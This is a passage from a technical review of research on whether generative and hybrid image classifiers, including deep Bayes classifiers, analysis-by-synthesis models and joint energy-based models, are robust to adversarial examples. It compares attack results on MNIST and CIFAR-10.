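Both detection and the off-manifold argument depend on a trained model giving high likelihood to natural images of the right kind and low likelihood to everything else. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found an exception. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The flow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images. It needed 2.39 bits per dimension to encode the house numbers and 3.46 to encode the CIFAR-10 images, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image, and fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

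The flow gave its highest likelihoods to a kind of image absent from its training data. Nalisnick and his co-authors found the same effect with a PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, a model that generates images from a short code. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. For a simplified flow, they could explain the gap in likelihoods by the average and variance of the pixel values and the curvature of the model. A high likelihood may therefore mean only that an image is smooth and easy to predict.

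Fetaya's group found a similar failure between classes. They blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions and measured the likelihood of each blend. On MNIST, the likelihood fell between the two digits, and every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through images to which the model assigns a low likelihood.

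The researchers suspected that the results for digits and photographs differed because a label explains more of a digit's image. Knowing that a digit is a 7 lets you predict most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat tells you little about its pose or background. To test this, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The classifier remained 98% accurate, but the blends became as probable as the CIFAR-10 blends had been. Success on plain digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

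### Adversarial examples on the surface

Even a perfect model of the surface could not detect an adversarial example that lies on it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed that such examples can exist, using two classes of points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A small ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran PGD, returning the point to its sphere after every step so that it stayed on the data surface and kept its true class. The attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

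They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. In n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With n = 500, the limit is about 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.21 at 99.9999%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any line that divides it in half, so even a small patch of errors is near almost everything. On this dataset, a generative objective could improve robustness only by reducing the number of errors.

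Natural images may not behave like this. The same attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and Salvatore's group estimates that the classes of CIFAR-10 have about 20. Gilmer and his co-authors also constructed a set that contained 1% of MNIST digits and was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network made errors on only 0.7% of digits, but its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows classifiers that are much more robust with the same accuracy.

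Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples near the surface formed by real images of handwriting, clothing and faces. They trained a generative model of each class and altered the code from which the model generates an image, so the attack could make only changes the model had learned. These examples were much harder to find than standard adversarial examples, and they changed something recognisable, such as the tail of an 8. The group regards them as ordinary generalisation errors. A defence that stopped only attacks that leave the surface would still stop most of the attacks researchers use.

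Fetaya's group proved that even an almost perfect generative classifier is not guaranteed to be protected. In an example with 500 dimensions, 99.9% of class 0 lies in a shell between radius 1 and 1.1, and the other 0.1% lies inside radius 1. Class 1 lies much further out, except for one point in a million inside radius 1. The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball of radius 1.1.

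In 500 dimensions, almost all of that ball's volume is in the shell, so the model differs from the truth by only about 0.03 bits per example. But it gives class 0 a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of falling inside radius 1, far below the one in a million for class 1. An attacker can move nearly any class 0 example inwards by at most 0.1, and the model will label it class 1. The move raises the example's likelihood, so a detector that looks for improbable images will not flag it. The data are artificial, and the proof does not show how often real models have such gaps.

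### The Boltzmann machine test

In the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and his co-authors ran the first direct test of generative training. They tested the hypothesis that it would make a model confident only on real data, using a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model with several hidden layers that can also classify. It didn't need the separate discriminative classifier that many generative models of the time required, which would have made it unclear what the attack had fooled. The attack could also compute gradients through the model's whole decision process.

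The model misclassified 0.88% of unaltered MNIST digits, but 97.5% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. The maxout network misclassified 89.4% of such images and the softmax classifier 99.9%. The paper concludes that "the mere fact of being generative is not alone sufficient", but allows that another form of generative training might work.

The result clearly shows that this model was vulnerable at that perturbation size, but not that generative training made it worse than maxout, because the two models also differ in architecture. The paper's summary lists models of the input distribution as not resistant to adversarial examples, but one model on one dataset is too little evidence for such a general claim.

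### What experiments should find

The arguments make different predictions about where any benefit should appear.

- If attacks work by leaving the surface, attacked images should be less probable than clean ones, even when the attacker tries to keep their likelihood high. Most of the benefit should appear when the classifier may refuse to answer. Researchers already disagree about whether attacked images have unusually high energy.
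- If modelling the whole image brings in sturdier features, fooling a generative classifier should take larger changes, even with attacks designed for it. The altered images should also start to look like the wrong class to a person.
- If the image term works only through shared weights, a hybrid with separate networks should gain nothing. With shared weights, any gain should remain when the classifier ignores p(x) at test time, and it should depend on the weight λ given to the image term in training.
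- If the label carries too few bits to influence training, better likelihoods need not bring better accuracy or robustness. Gains on MNIST should shrink on photographs, where the label explains much less of the image.

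## Are classifiers that compare image likelihoods harder to fool?

Around 2018, two groups independently used variational autoencoders to build classifiers that learn p(x | y) and compare how likely the image is under each label. Both reported that their classifiers were much more robust than standard networks. A later attack almost completely defeated one of the designs. The other still looks robust to some kinds of image changes, though only on handwritten digits.

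### How a deep Bayes classifier works

Li and colleagues called their design deep Bayes. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a short code z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. For MNIST, the code has 64 numbers. The encoder gives an average and a spread for each number, so each random draw produces a slightly different code.

They compared seven ways of connecting the image x, the code z and the label y. Two of them show the difference between generative and discriminative designs most clearly:

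- **GBZ** (generative) treats the code as the common source of the image and the label, p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y | z) p(x | z). One network draws the image from the code and another predicts the label from it.
- **DBX** (discriminative) goes from the image to the code and from the code to the label, using p(z | x) p(y | z). No part of it has to redraw the image, and the image's own probability cancels when the classifier compares labels.

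GBZ and DBX use the same kind of label network, and in both designs the information about the label must pass through the code. Comparing them is therefore better controlled than most comparisons.

Training should make the real images and labels probable, but calculating p(x, y) exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible code. Li and colleagues instead maximised a lower bound:

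log p(x, y) ≥ average of [log p(x, z, y) − log q(z | x, y)]

The average is over codes drawn from q, the encoder's distribution for that image and label. For GBZ, the bracket splits into four terms:

log p(x | z) + log p(y | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y)

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the image, and the second rewards the correct label. The last two keep the encoder's codes close to a standard distribution.

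To classify an image, GBZ tries every label in turn. For each one, the encoder draws K = 10 codes, and the classifier estimates

p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ | x, y)

Dividing by q, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for the encoder sampling some codes more often than others. The classifier then picks the label with the highest estimate.

The estimate is random, so the classifier can give different answers for the same image. Suppose it draws three codes, and the logarithms of the ratios are −100, −103 and −105 for "4" and −102 each time for "9". The logarithms of the average ratios are −101.0 for "4" and −102 for "9", so the answer is "4". But the largest ratio dominates the average. If a new draw gives −103 instead of −100, the estimate for "4" drops to −103.3 and the answer changes to "9".

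### Promising first results

Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-binary, which contains only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. They used FGSM, 40-step PGD and the momentum iterative method, which is similar to PGD but follows a running average of its gradients. The table gives accuracy under each attack, with L∞ budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Classifier and attack | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-binary, 0.02 | CIFAR-binary, 0.05 | CIFAR-binary, 0.1 |
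|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ, FGSM | 92.5% | 80.3% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| GBZ, PGD | 85.1% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 93.7% | 83.9% | 67.4% |
| GBZ, momentum | 79.6% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 89.4% | 71.5% | 40.4% |
| DBX, FGSM | 91.6% | 77.8% | 58.1% | 78.6% | 50.7% | 31.7% |
| DBX, PGD | 58.0% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| DBX, momentum | 66.7% | 28.7% | 19.7% | 38.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% |

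Their summary figures for GBZ under PGD are 30.8% on MNIST across all budgets up to 0.3, and 65.6% on CIFAR-binary across all budgets up to 0.1.

GBZ looks far more robust than DBX under PGD, but on MNIST the difference depends on the attack. Under the more damaging of the two iterative attacks for each classifier, GBZ scores 5.6% and DBX 6.0% at ε = 0.3. The other three generative designs also fell below 10% under the momentum attack. The original paper therefore already contained good evidence that these classifiers were not robust on MNIST at that budget, although GBZ kept a lead at smaller budgets.

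The lead on CIFAR-binary is much larger, at 71.5% against 4.2% for ε = 0.05. These scores cover only the 1,577 test images that every model classified correctly before the attack, so they don't reflect GBZ's lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 89.4% compared with 96.0% for DBX.

Li and colleagues chose two classes because their generative classifiers struggled with all ten. Two of the purely generative designs had clean accuracies below 50% on the full CIFAR-10. To improve on this, they trained the generative classifier to model features from VGG16, a standard image network with 93.6% clean accuracy, instead of the pixels. This raised clean accuracy to around 90%.

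The combination also looked more robust. At ε = 0.02 (about 5/255), PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy to 0.6%. A GBZ classifier using features from VGG16's ninth convolutional layer still had 38.3% accuracy, while DBX with the same features had 3.0%. The choice of layer mattered a lot, since GBZ had only 6.1% accuracy with features from a later layer.

### Checking for masked gradients

Misleading gradients might explain these results, so Li and colleagues also tried attacks that did not use the classifier's own gradients. They trained substitute networks to imitate each classifier, then tested the classifier on adversarial images made to fool the substitutes. They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's output scores.

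Every alternative attack was less effective than white-box PGD. On MNIST, GBZ kept 30.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, 50.6% under attacks built on a substitute model trained on its output probabilities, 66.8% when the substitute was trained only on its labels, and 79.0% under SPSA at ε = 0.3. The group concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

The checks show that the gradients carried some useful information, but not that PGD used it well. A noisy score also makes slopes harder to estimate from outputs, so SPSA could fail for the same reason as PGD.

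Another test in the paper's appendix points to this problem. When PGD took the random codes into account, GBZ's accuracy at ε = 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5%. The researchers then modified the attack to also avoid a detector that rejected images with a low joint probability p(x, y). The more weight the attack put on avoiding detection, the worse it became at changing the label, so they concluded that an attacker could not defeat the classifier and the detector together.

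### The 2020 attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences and found attacks that got past all of them. Among the deep Bayes models, they chose GBZ because it had looked the most robust. Its accuracy had stayed above zero even under unreasonably large changes to the images (0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10), which suggested to them that the original attacks were failing.

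Running PGD for longer did not help the attack. But trying a few thousand random changes to each MNIST image reduced accuracy to below 50%. This drop came from noise in GBZ's estimates, not from the changes themselves. The noise made GBZ misclassify an unaltered test image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until GBZ misclassified it. Drawing more codes would fix this but make classification slower.

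To find adversarial images that worked reliably, Tramèr and colleagues compared GBZ's four terms and found that only the label term, log p(y | z), differed much between the correct label and the wrong ones. They therefore ran ordinary PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 codes instead of 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

This result undermines the main argument for GBZ, which was that its ability to reconstruct the image would make it robust. The quality of the reconstruction had little influence on which label GBZ chose. Although the likelihood covered the whole image, the decision came mostly from a small discriminative network inside the model.

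The detector failed too. On CIFAR-10, the attackers changed the image until its VGG16 features resembled those of a real image from another class. The generative classifier received only these features, so it could not distinguish the two images, and the attack succeeded against both the classifier and the detector every time. Li and colleagues had warned that such an attack might be possible. On MNIST, GBZ's randomness limited each adversarial image to a success rate of about 90%. When the attackers fixed the random draws, which did not affect clean accuracy, the rate rose to 100%.

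Adversarial training does much better on CIFAR-10. The network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) kept 46% accuracy in its original tests and 44% on RobustBench at 8/255. The new attack's results do not show whether GBZ is more robust than DBX at smaller budgets, because Tramèr and colleagues did not run the attack on both. They also did not test the CIFAR-binary classifier, where the lead had been largest.

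### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, took a different approach, called analysis by synthesis (ABS). They trained ten separate variational autoencoders, one for each digit. To classify an image, ABS asks how well each autoencoder can redraw it:

score(c) = maximum over z of [−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z)]

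Here G_c(z) is the image that the decoder for digit c produces from the code z, and σ sets how much a poor copy affects the score. The penalty is larger for unusual codes. The classifier picks the digit with the best score, and a final step adjusts the confidence.

An attacker might fool an encoder, so ABS does not use one at test time. It tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. This is slow, but the label now depends on how good the copy is.

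It also leads to a guarantee that small enough changes to an image cannot change its label. For example, ignoring the penalty, an image might be at an L2 distance of 4 from the closest "3" that ABS can draw and 6 from the closest drawing of any other digit. A change of length ε can increase the first distance by at most ε and reduce the second by at most ε. The label therefore cannot change while 4 + ε is less than 6 − ε, which holds for any change shorter than 1.

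With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.69 on MNIST, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best code, which they considered a good approximation but did not prove.

They also built Binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel to black or white. The table gives accuracy under the best attack they found for each image. L0 is the number of pixels changed.

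| Classifier | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Standard network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (L∞) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS does very well under the L2 and L0 budgets but very poorly under the L∞ budget. These results are compatible because the L∞ budget allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.3, which gives an L2 length of 8.4, more than five times the L2 budget in the table.

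Most of Binary ABS's success under L∞ comes from rounding. A stroke that is almost white still rounds to white after the attacker darkens it by 0.3. The standard network with rounding scores 64% without any generative model, and the generative part adds at most 13 points. Under the other two norms, the gain over the rounded network is larger, at 36 and 44 points.

The adversarially trained network was robust only under the norm used in its training. Its lead over Binary ABS also depends on the size of the changes allowed, because it was trained on changes of up to 0.3. The median L∞ change needed to fool it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS.

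The adversarial images for ABS also fit the argument that a generative classifier has to account for the whole image. Many looked partway between the original digit and the digit ABS mistook it for, while those for the standard network were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Unlike the standard and adversarially trained networks, ABS did not give confident answers to noise-like images.

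### How strong were the attacks on ABS?

The search for the best code prevents an attacker from calculating ABS's gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They estimated the gradients numerically, tested ABS on adversarial images made to fool other networks, and used attacks that need only the predicted label. They also designed an attack for ABS that gradually moves the image towards the best drawing of another digit.

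This was a serious effort, but it shows that an attack designed for a particular model can still be a poor test of it. The custom attack left Binary ABS with 97% accuracy under the L2 budget, while the full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 39%.

Later comparisons have not settled the question. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares ABS with networks trained against several norms, but reuses the original ABS figures and labels them as upper bounds. Tramèr and colleagues left readers to find out whether their attacks on deep Bayes would also work on ABS. The attack on the label term cannot transfer directly, because ABS has no separate label network. An attacker would have to get the wrong autoencoder to copy the image better than the right one does.

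Fetaya and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers that compare likelihoods from flows, which calculate them exactly and so need neither random estimates nor a search for a code. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based method that looks for a small L2 change, fooled these classifiers on every image within an L2 distance of 1.5. ABS had kept 80% accuracy at that distance.

The flows did better when they could reject improbable images. A Carlini–Wagner attack that also optimized for high likelihood got past both the classifier and the detector on only 14–17% of digits. But the boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions, got past both on 36–43%, even though it wasn't designed to avoid the detector. A version that was designed to avoid the detector succeeded on none, so it was clearly the weaker attack here.

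On CIFAR-10, the adaptive boundary attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on every image, within an L2 distance of only 33/255. The attack starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the image being attacked. The model did not assign low likelihoods to the images along the way, which matches what Fetaya and colleagues had found with blended photographs.

### Why MNIST is a special case

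The rounding in Binary ABS relies on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels, and Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the method does not work on colour images. ABS itself reached only 54% clean accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, so its robustness there would mean little.

Perturbation budgets on MNIST can also be large enough to change the digit that people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits and asked people to label them. An alteration counted as a success when at least about 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, an automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits. With a budget of 0.4, changes made by hand succeeded on 88%.

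A classifier that keeps the original label on such an image is wrong, although its answer counts as correct in the usual test. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 12% of the images altered by hand.

The same problem may affect the ABS results. In one of the study's examples, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. The median number of pixels needed to fool Binary ABS was 36. Either the attacks missed smaller changes that would have worked, or Binary ABS sometimes keeps its answer after the image has become a different digit. A higher score on MNIST is therefore not always better. When the study appeared, MNIST was the only image dataset on which networks had achieved strong robustness at large budgets.

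### Generative heads on pretrained features

*Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, gives two reasons why methods like ABS struggle with photographs. First, a powerful generator can reproduce images unlike those it was trained on, so a model of cats might also produce a good copy of a dog. Second, comparing two photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether they show the same thing. The thesis proposes remedies for both.

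Using features from a pretrained network is another way to address the second problem, because images of the same kind of object tend to have similar features. After the attack on deep Bayes, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) developed this approach further in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, attaching a generative classifier to VGG networks. Their classifier models the original image as well as its features, and it has a separate code for adversarial changes, although it trains only on unaltered images.

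Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues report that FGSM lowered its accuracy by less than 10 points at every ε up to 0.2, and that under 30-step PGD it kept over 80% at ε = 0.05 and about 50% at ε = 0.1.

These numbers are hard to interpret because it is unclear which norm PGD used. The paper says L2, which would make its largest budget less than half of RobustBench's standard L2 budget of 0.5. But plain VGG16's accuracy falls below 20% at budgets under 0.05, which looks more like Li and colleagues' L∞ results. If the norm is L∞, 0.05 is about 13/255, and the classifier would outperform the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard at a larger budget than the leaderboard uses, which would be extraordinary for a classifier trained only on clean images.

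Zhao and colleagues used standard FGSM and PGD attacks, which were not adaptive. They do not report averaging over the random codes, matching features or running AutoAttack. They compare their classifier with GBZ on VGG16 features, treating GBZ as a robust baseline without mentioning that Tramèr and colleagues had defeated it. Their baselines do not include a standard adversarially trained network.

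The small drop under FGSM and the much larger one under PGD are also consistent with masked gradients. The classifier uses the original image as well as the VGG features, so matching the features might not be enough to fool it. That depends on how much the image contributes to the decision. An attacker could check this by comparing the terms of the score across labels, as Tramèr and colleagues did for GBZ.

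## Does adding an image-modelling term to the training loss improve robustness?

Deep Bayes and ABS differ from a standard network in almost every part, so their results can't isolate the effect of learning to model images. A joint energy-based model (JEM) allows a much fairer test because it is an ordinary classifier with an extra term, log p(x), in its training loss. This term cancels when the model compares labels, so any gain in robustness must come from how the term changes the shared weights during training.

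### A density hidden in the logits

An energy function assigns a number to every image, with lower numbers for more probable images. Grathwohl and colleagues used the logits of a classifier for this. They defined the energy of an image together with a label as minus the logit for that label:

E(x, y) = −f(x)[y], so p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all images and labels add up to one. Summing over the labels gives the probability and energy of the image alone:

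p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z and E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax formula for p(y | x), so every trained classifier already has an energy function. Standard training does not optimize this function to model images.

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives label probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the energy is −log 11.11 = −2.41. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the label probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −5.41, which makes the image about 20 times as probable. The standard training loss depends only on the label probabilities, so a JEM can use the overall level of the logits to model the images.

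The cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two energies, E(x, y) − E(x). An attack can therefore succeed by raising the first or lowering the second:

| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Rabbit logit | p(dog given x) | E(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24% | −2.41 |
| Attack that lowers the cat logit | −3 | 1 | 0 | 72% | −1.33 |
| Attack that raises the dog logit | 2 | 6 | 0 | 98% | −6.02 |

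Both attacks change the label to "dog". The first makes the image about a third as probable as before, and the second makes it 37 times as probable. So attacked images can have higher or lower energy than clean ones, depending on which logits the attack changes.

### Training the image term

A JEM's training loss is the cross-entropy minus log p(x). Nobody can compute log p(x) itself, because Z includes a contribution from each of the roughly 10^7398 possible 8-bit CIFAR-10 images. But training needs only its gradient with respect to the weights:

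∇ log p(x) = average of ∇E(x′) − ∇E(x)

The average is over images x′ drawn from the model's distribution. It comes from differentiating log Z, and the most probable images contribute most to Z. Following this gradient lowers the energy of the real photograph and raises the energy of images the model generates. If the generated images had the same distribution as the photographs, the two effects would cancel on average.

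Langevin sampling generates the images x′. It starts from random pixels and repeatedly moves them towards lower energy, with some added noise:

x′ ← x′ − (α/2) ∇ₓE(x′) + noise

If the noise has variance α and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the images approach true samples from the model. This takes too many steps to be practical, so Grathwohl and colleagues used α = 2 and reduced the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A variance of 2 would give a standard deviation of 1.41, about 140 times as much, so their sampler is closer to plain gradient descent on the energy.

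Each training step used 20 sampling steps, each taking about as much computation as an ordinary training step. To save time, the researchers kept 10,000 earlier samples in a buffer and started from one of them 95% of the time and from random pixels otherwise.

Grathwohl and colleagues split the objective into a label term, log p(y | x), and an image term, log p(x), so that the label term stays exact and the approximate samples bias only the image term. When they used log p(x | y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

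They also pointed out that this procedure resembles adversarial training. Both methods use gradient steps on the pixels to find images that produce a particular response in the network, then adjust the weights to weaken that response. But adversarial training searches close to each training photograph, while Langevin sampling starts from noise or an old sample and can end up anywhere. The last row of the table shows why this difference might matter. If the dog logit rises steeply near a cat photograph, it creates a small region of low energy there. The image term would remove that region if a sample reached it, but nothing directs the samples there. On this reasoning, a JEM should gain some robustness, but less than an adversarially trained network.

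### Why training collapses

JEM training works only while real and generated images have similar energies. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the buffer occasionally supplied an image with unusually high energy, whose gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others and disrupted the weights. Limiting the gradients or discarding unusual images either failed to solve the problem or harmed performance. Lowering the learning rate and taking more sampling steps helped, but made training slower.

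Knopov (2026) tried to reproduce the model in a study comparing two ways of generating the training samples. One run reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the original figure, before it collapsed. All four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, although the original schedule lasted 150 epochs and Knopov used 40 sampling steps from the start. The length of the weight gradient, which had never exceeded 31.8 in normal training after the first epoch, jumped to about 75,000 in one run and 84,000 in another. In those two runs, the average energy of the generated images rose from about −0.3 to more than 37, while that of the real images rose only to about 1 or less. This fits the explanation that an outlier in the buffer triggered the collapse, but Knopov did not identify the image responsible.

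The energies also varied between runs. Knopov measured how often a CIFAR-10 photograph was more probable under the model than a house number from SVHN. Guessing would score 0.5, and Grathwohl and colleagues had reported 0.67. Knopov's two standard runs peaked at 0.57 and 0.61, and half of the 14 checkpoints scored below 0.5. So a JEM can classify images accurately but model their probabilities poorly. A robustness figure from a single run may also be less reliable than it looks.

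### The original robustness tests

Grathwohl and colleagues had JEM classify attacked CIFAR-10 images both directly and after refining them with one or ten steps of Langevin sampling. This refinement might undo the attack by moving the image to a nearby point with lower energy.

Their main attack was PGD with 40 steps and 20 random restarts, under both L∞ and L2 budgets. It went through the refinement: the attacker could compute gradients through the sampling steps and averaged over five random runs of them. The results, which they report only as curves, show three things:

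- Without refinement, JEM was noticeably more robust than a network with standard classifier training.
- Refinement made it more robust still, and ten steps helped more than one.
- Adversarial training did better at many budgets.

The result for JEM without refinement matters most here, because a refined JEM differs from an ordinary classifier in its test procedure as well as its weights. It is also the easiest to trust, since the unrefined model gives the same output every time and has no loop that could block the gradients. The researchers did not report FGSM accuracy. They attacked only 300 images, so the 95% margin on an accuracy of 50% is almost ±6 percentage points.

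Two gradient-free attacks were less successful than PGD, so the researchers concluded that vanishing gradients did not explain the result. This rules out a complete failure of the gradients, but as the deep Bayes results showed, PGD can outperform weak attacks without being strong itself. Better evidence comes from images that the researchers generated from noise so that each network would confidently classify them as cars. The standard network did so while the images were still unstructured noise, whereas JEM's images developed recognisable parts of cars, which suggests that JEM had learned more robust features.

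The evidence for refinement is weaker. Adversarial images made for the unrefined network often stopped working after refinement, but they were not designed to withstand it. The researchers expected more than ten refinement steps to help further, but lacked the resources to test this by attacking such a system.

Refinement doesn't require a hybrid classifier. *Stochastic Security* (2020) refines each image with a separate energy-based model, then passes it to a classifier with standard training. It reports results competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, including under adaptive white-box attacks. PixelDefend also looked strong until Athalye and colleagues found a way to attack through its long search, so these results may not hold up. Even if they do, they support cleaning images before classification rather than adding an image term to the classifier's loss.

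### An earlier energy-based classifier

Du and Mordatch (2019) had already reported robustness without adversarial training in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. They trained a network to compute an energy for an image under each class and picked the class with the lowest energy. The network classified only 49.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it outperformed the adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues under L∞ attacks with ε above 13, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale.

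Du and Mordatch attacked their classifier with 20 steps of PGD on the energies, but the classifier then took ten sampling steps before giving its answer. The attack did not backpropagate through these sampling steps. They had tried including them, but the attack became less successful, which may mean only that the gradients became harder to use.

Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack. The earlier model still did better than JEM at L∞ budgets above 12, and better than adversarial training above 18. The attack was again gradient-based, so it could have missed adversarial examples at the larger budgets.

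Even if the robustness is real, the image objective may not be the cause. Du and Mordatch used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, to prevent sharp changes in the energy from making sampling unstable. This limit also makes it harder for a small change in the pixels to produce a large change in the output. Their comparison did not include a standard classifier with the same limit, so it can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the image objective.

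### Image terms without Langevin sampling

If modelling the density of images is what protects a JEM, a term that does this badly should help less. *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning* provides a rough test. Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel replaced Langevin sampling with a comparison between training images:

log p(x | y) ≈ log [exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(xᵢ)[y])]

The image-modelling term compares a photograph's cat logit with the cat logits of other photographs, whereas cross-entropy compares it with the same photograph's dog and rabbit logits. If a cat photograph has a cat logit of 5 and three other images have cat logits of 1, 0 and −1, the exponential of its logit is about 0.97 of the sum of all four exponentials. Liu and Abbeel compared each image with up to 65,536 stored outputs, mostly from images of other classes. The method does not generate images during training.

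They report that this gave "comparable robustness with JEM" under PGD in both norms, but they again present the results as curves and give no FGSM figures. Weighting the two terms equally worked best. Without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values, their classifier was 94.6% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 93.6% for a standard network and 92.9% for JEM.

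Liu and Abbeel suspected that their term mainly teaches the network to separate classes, not to estimate density, because the model generated better images after they added JEM's image term. If so, much of the robustness they measured does not depend on learning an accurate p(x). Their model was also far better than JEM at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers (a score of 0.96 against 0.67), but this brought no obvious advantage under attack. The comparison would be more convincing with AutoAttack or a black-box attack, because PGD has often overstated robustness.

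Introspective networks are similar to JEM but predate it, and are one of the few hybrids with published FGSM results. In *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017) generated images by adjusting noise to raise a classifier's score for a class. They then trained the classifier to reject those images and repeated the process.

On MNIST, FGSM produced 5,111 images that fooled a baseline convolutional network, and 3,134 of them also fooled the introspective network. FGSM used the baseline's gradients to make these images, so the attack was white-box on the baseline but a transfer attack on the introspective network. The 39% difference in errors therefore doesn't compare the two networks under the same attack conditions.

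The fairer comparison uses each network's own gradients. FGSM then fooled the introspective network on 2,679 images, about half as many as for the baseline. But this count understates how vulnerable the introspective network was, because images made for another network fooled it more often, on 3,134 images. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of masked gradients. Jin and colleagues also found that 2,079 of the 2,679 images fooled the baseline, so the two networks shared many weaknesses.

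### Hybrids under AutoAttack

*Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several hybrids on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. One was SADA-JEM, a later version of JEM that adds a training method that smooths the energy and no longer uses altered copies of the photographs to train the image term.

Their comparison doesn't include a standard supervised network, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists a result for one under the same attack and budget. The table also includes the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the features of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

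| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% | not given |
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.93% | 9.41 |
| Adversarially trained | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |

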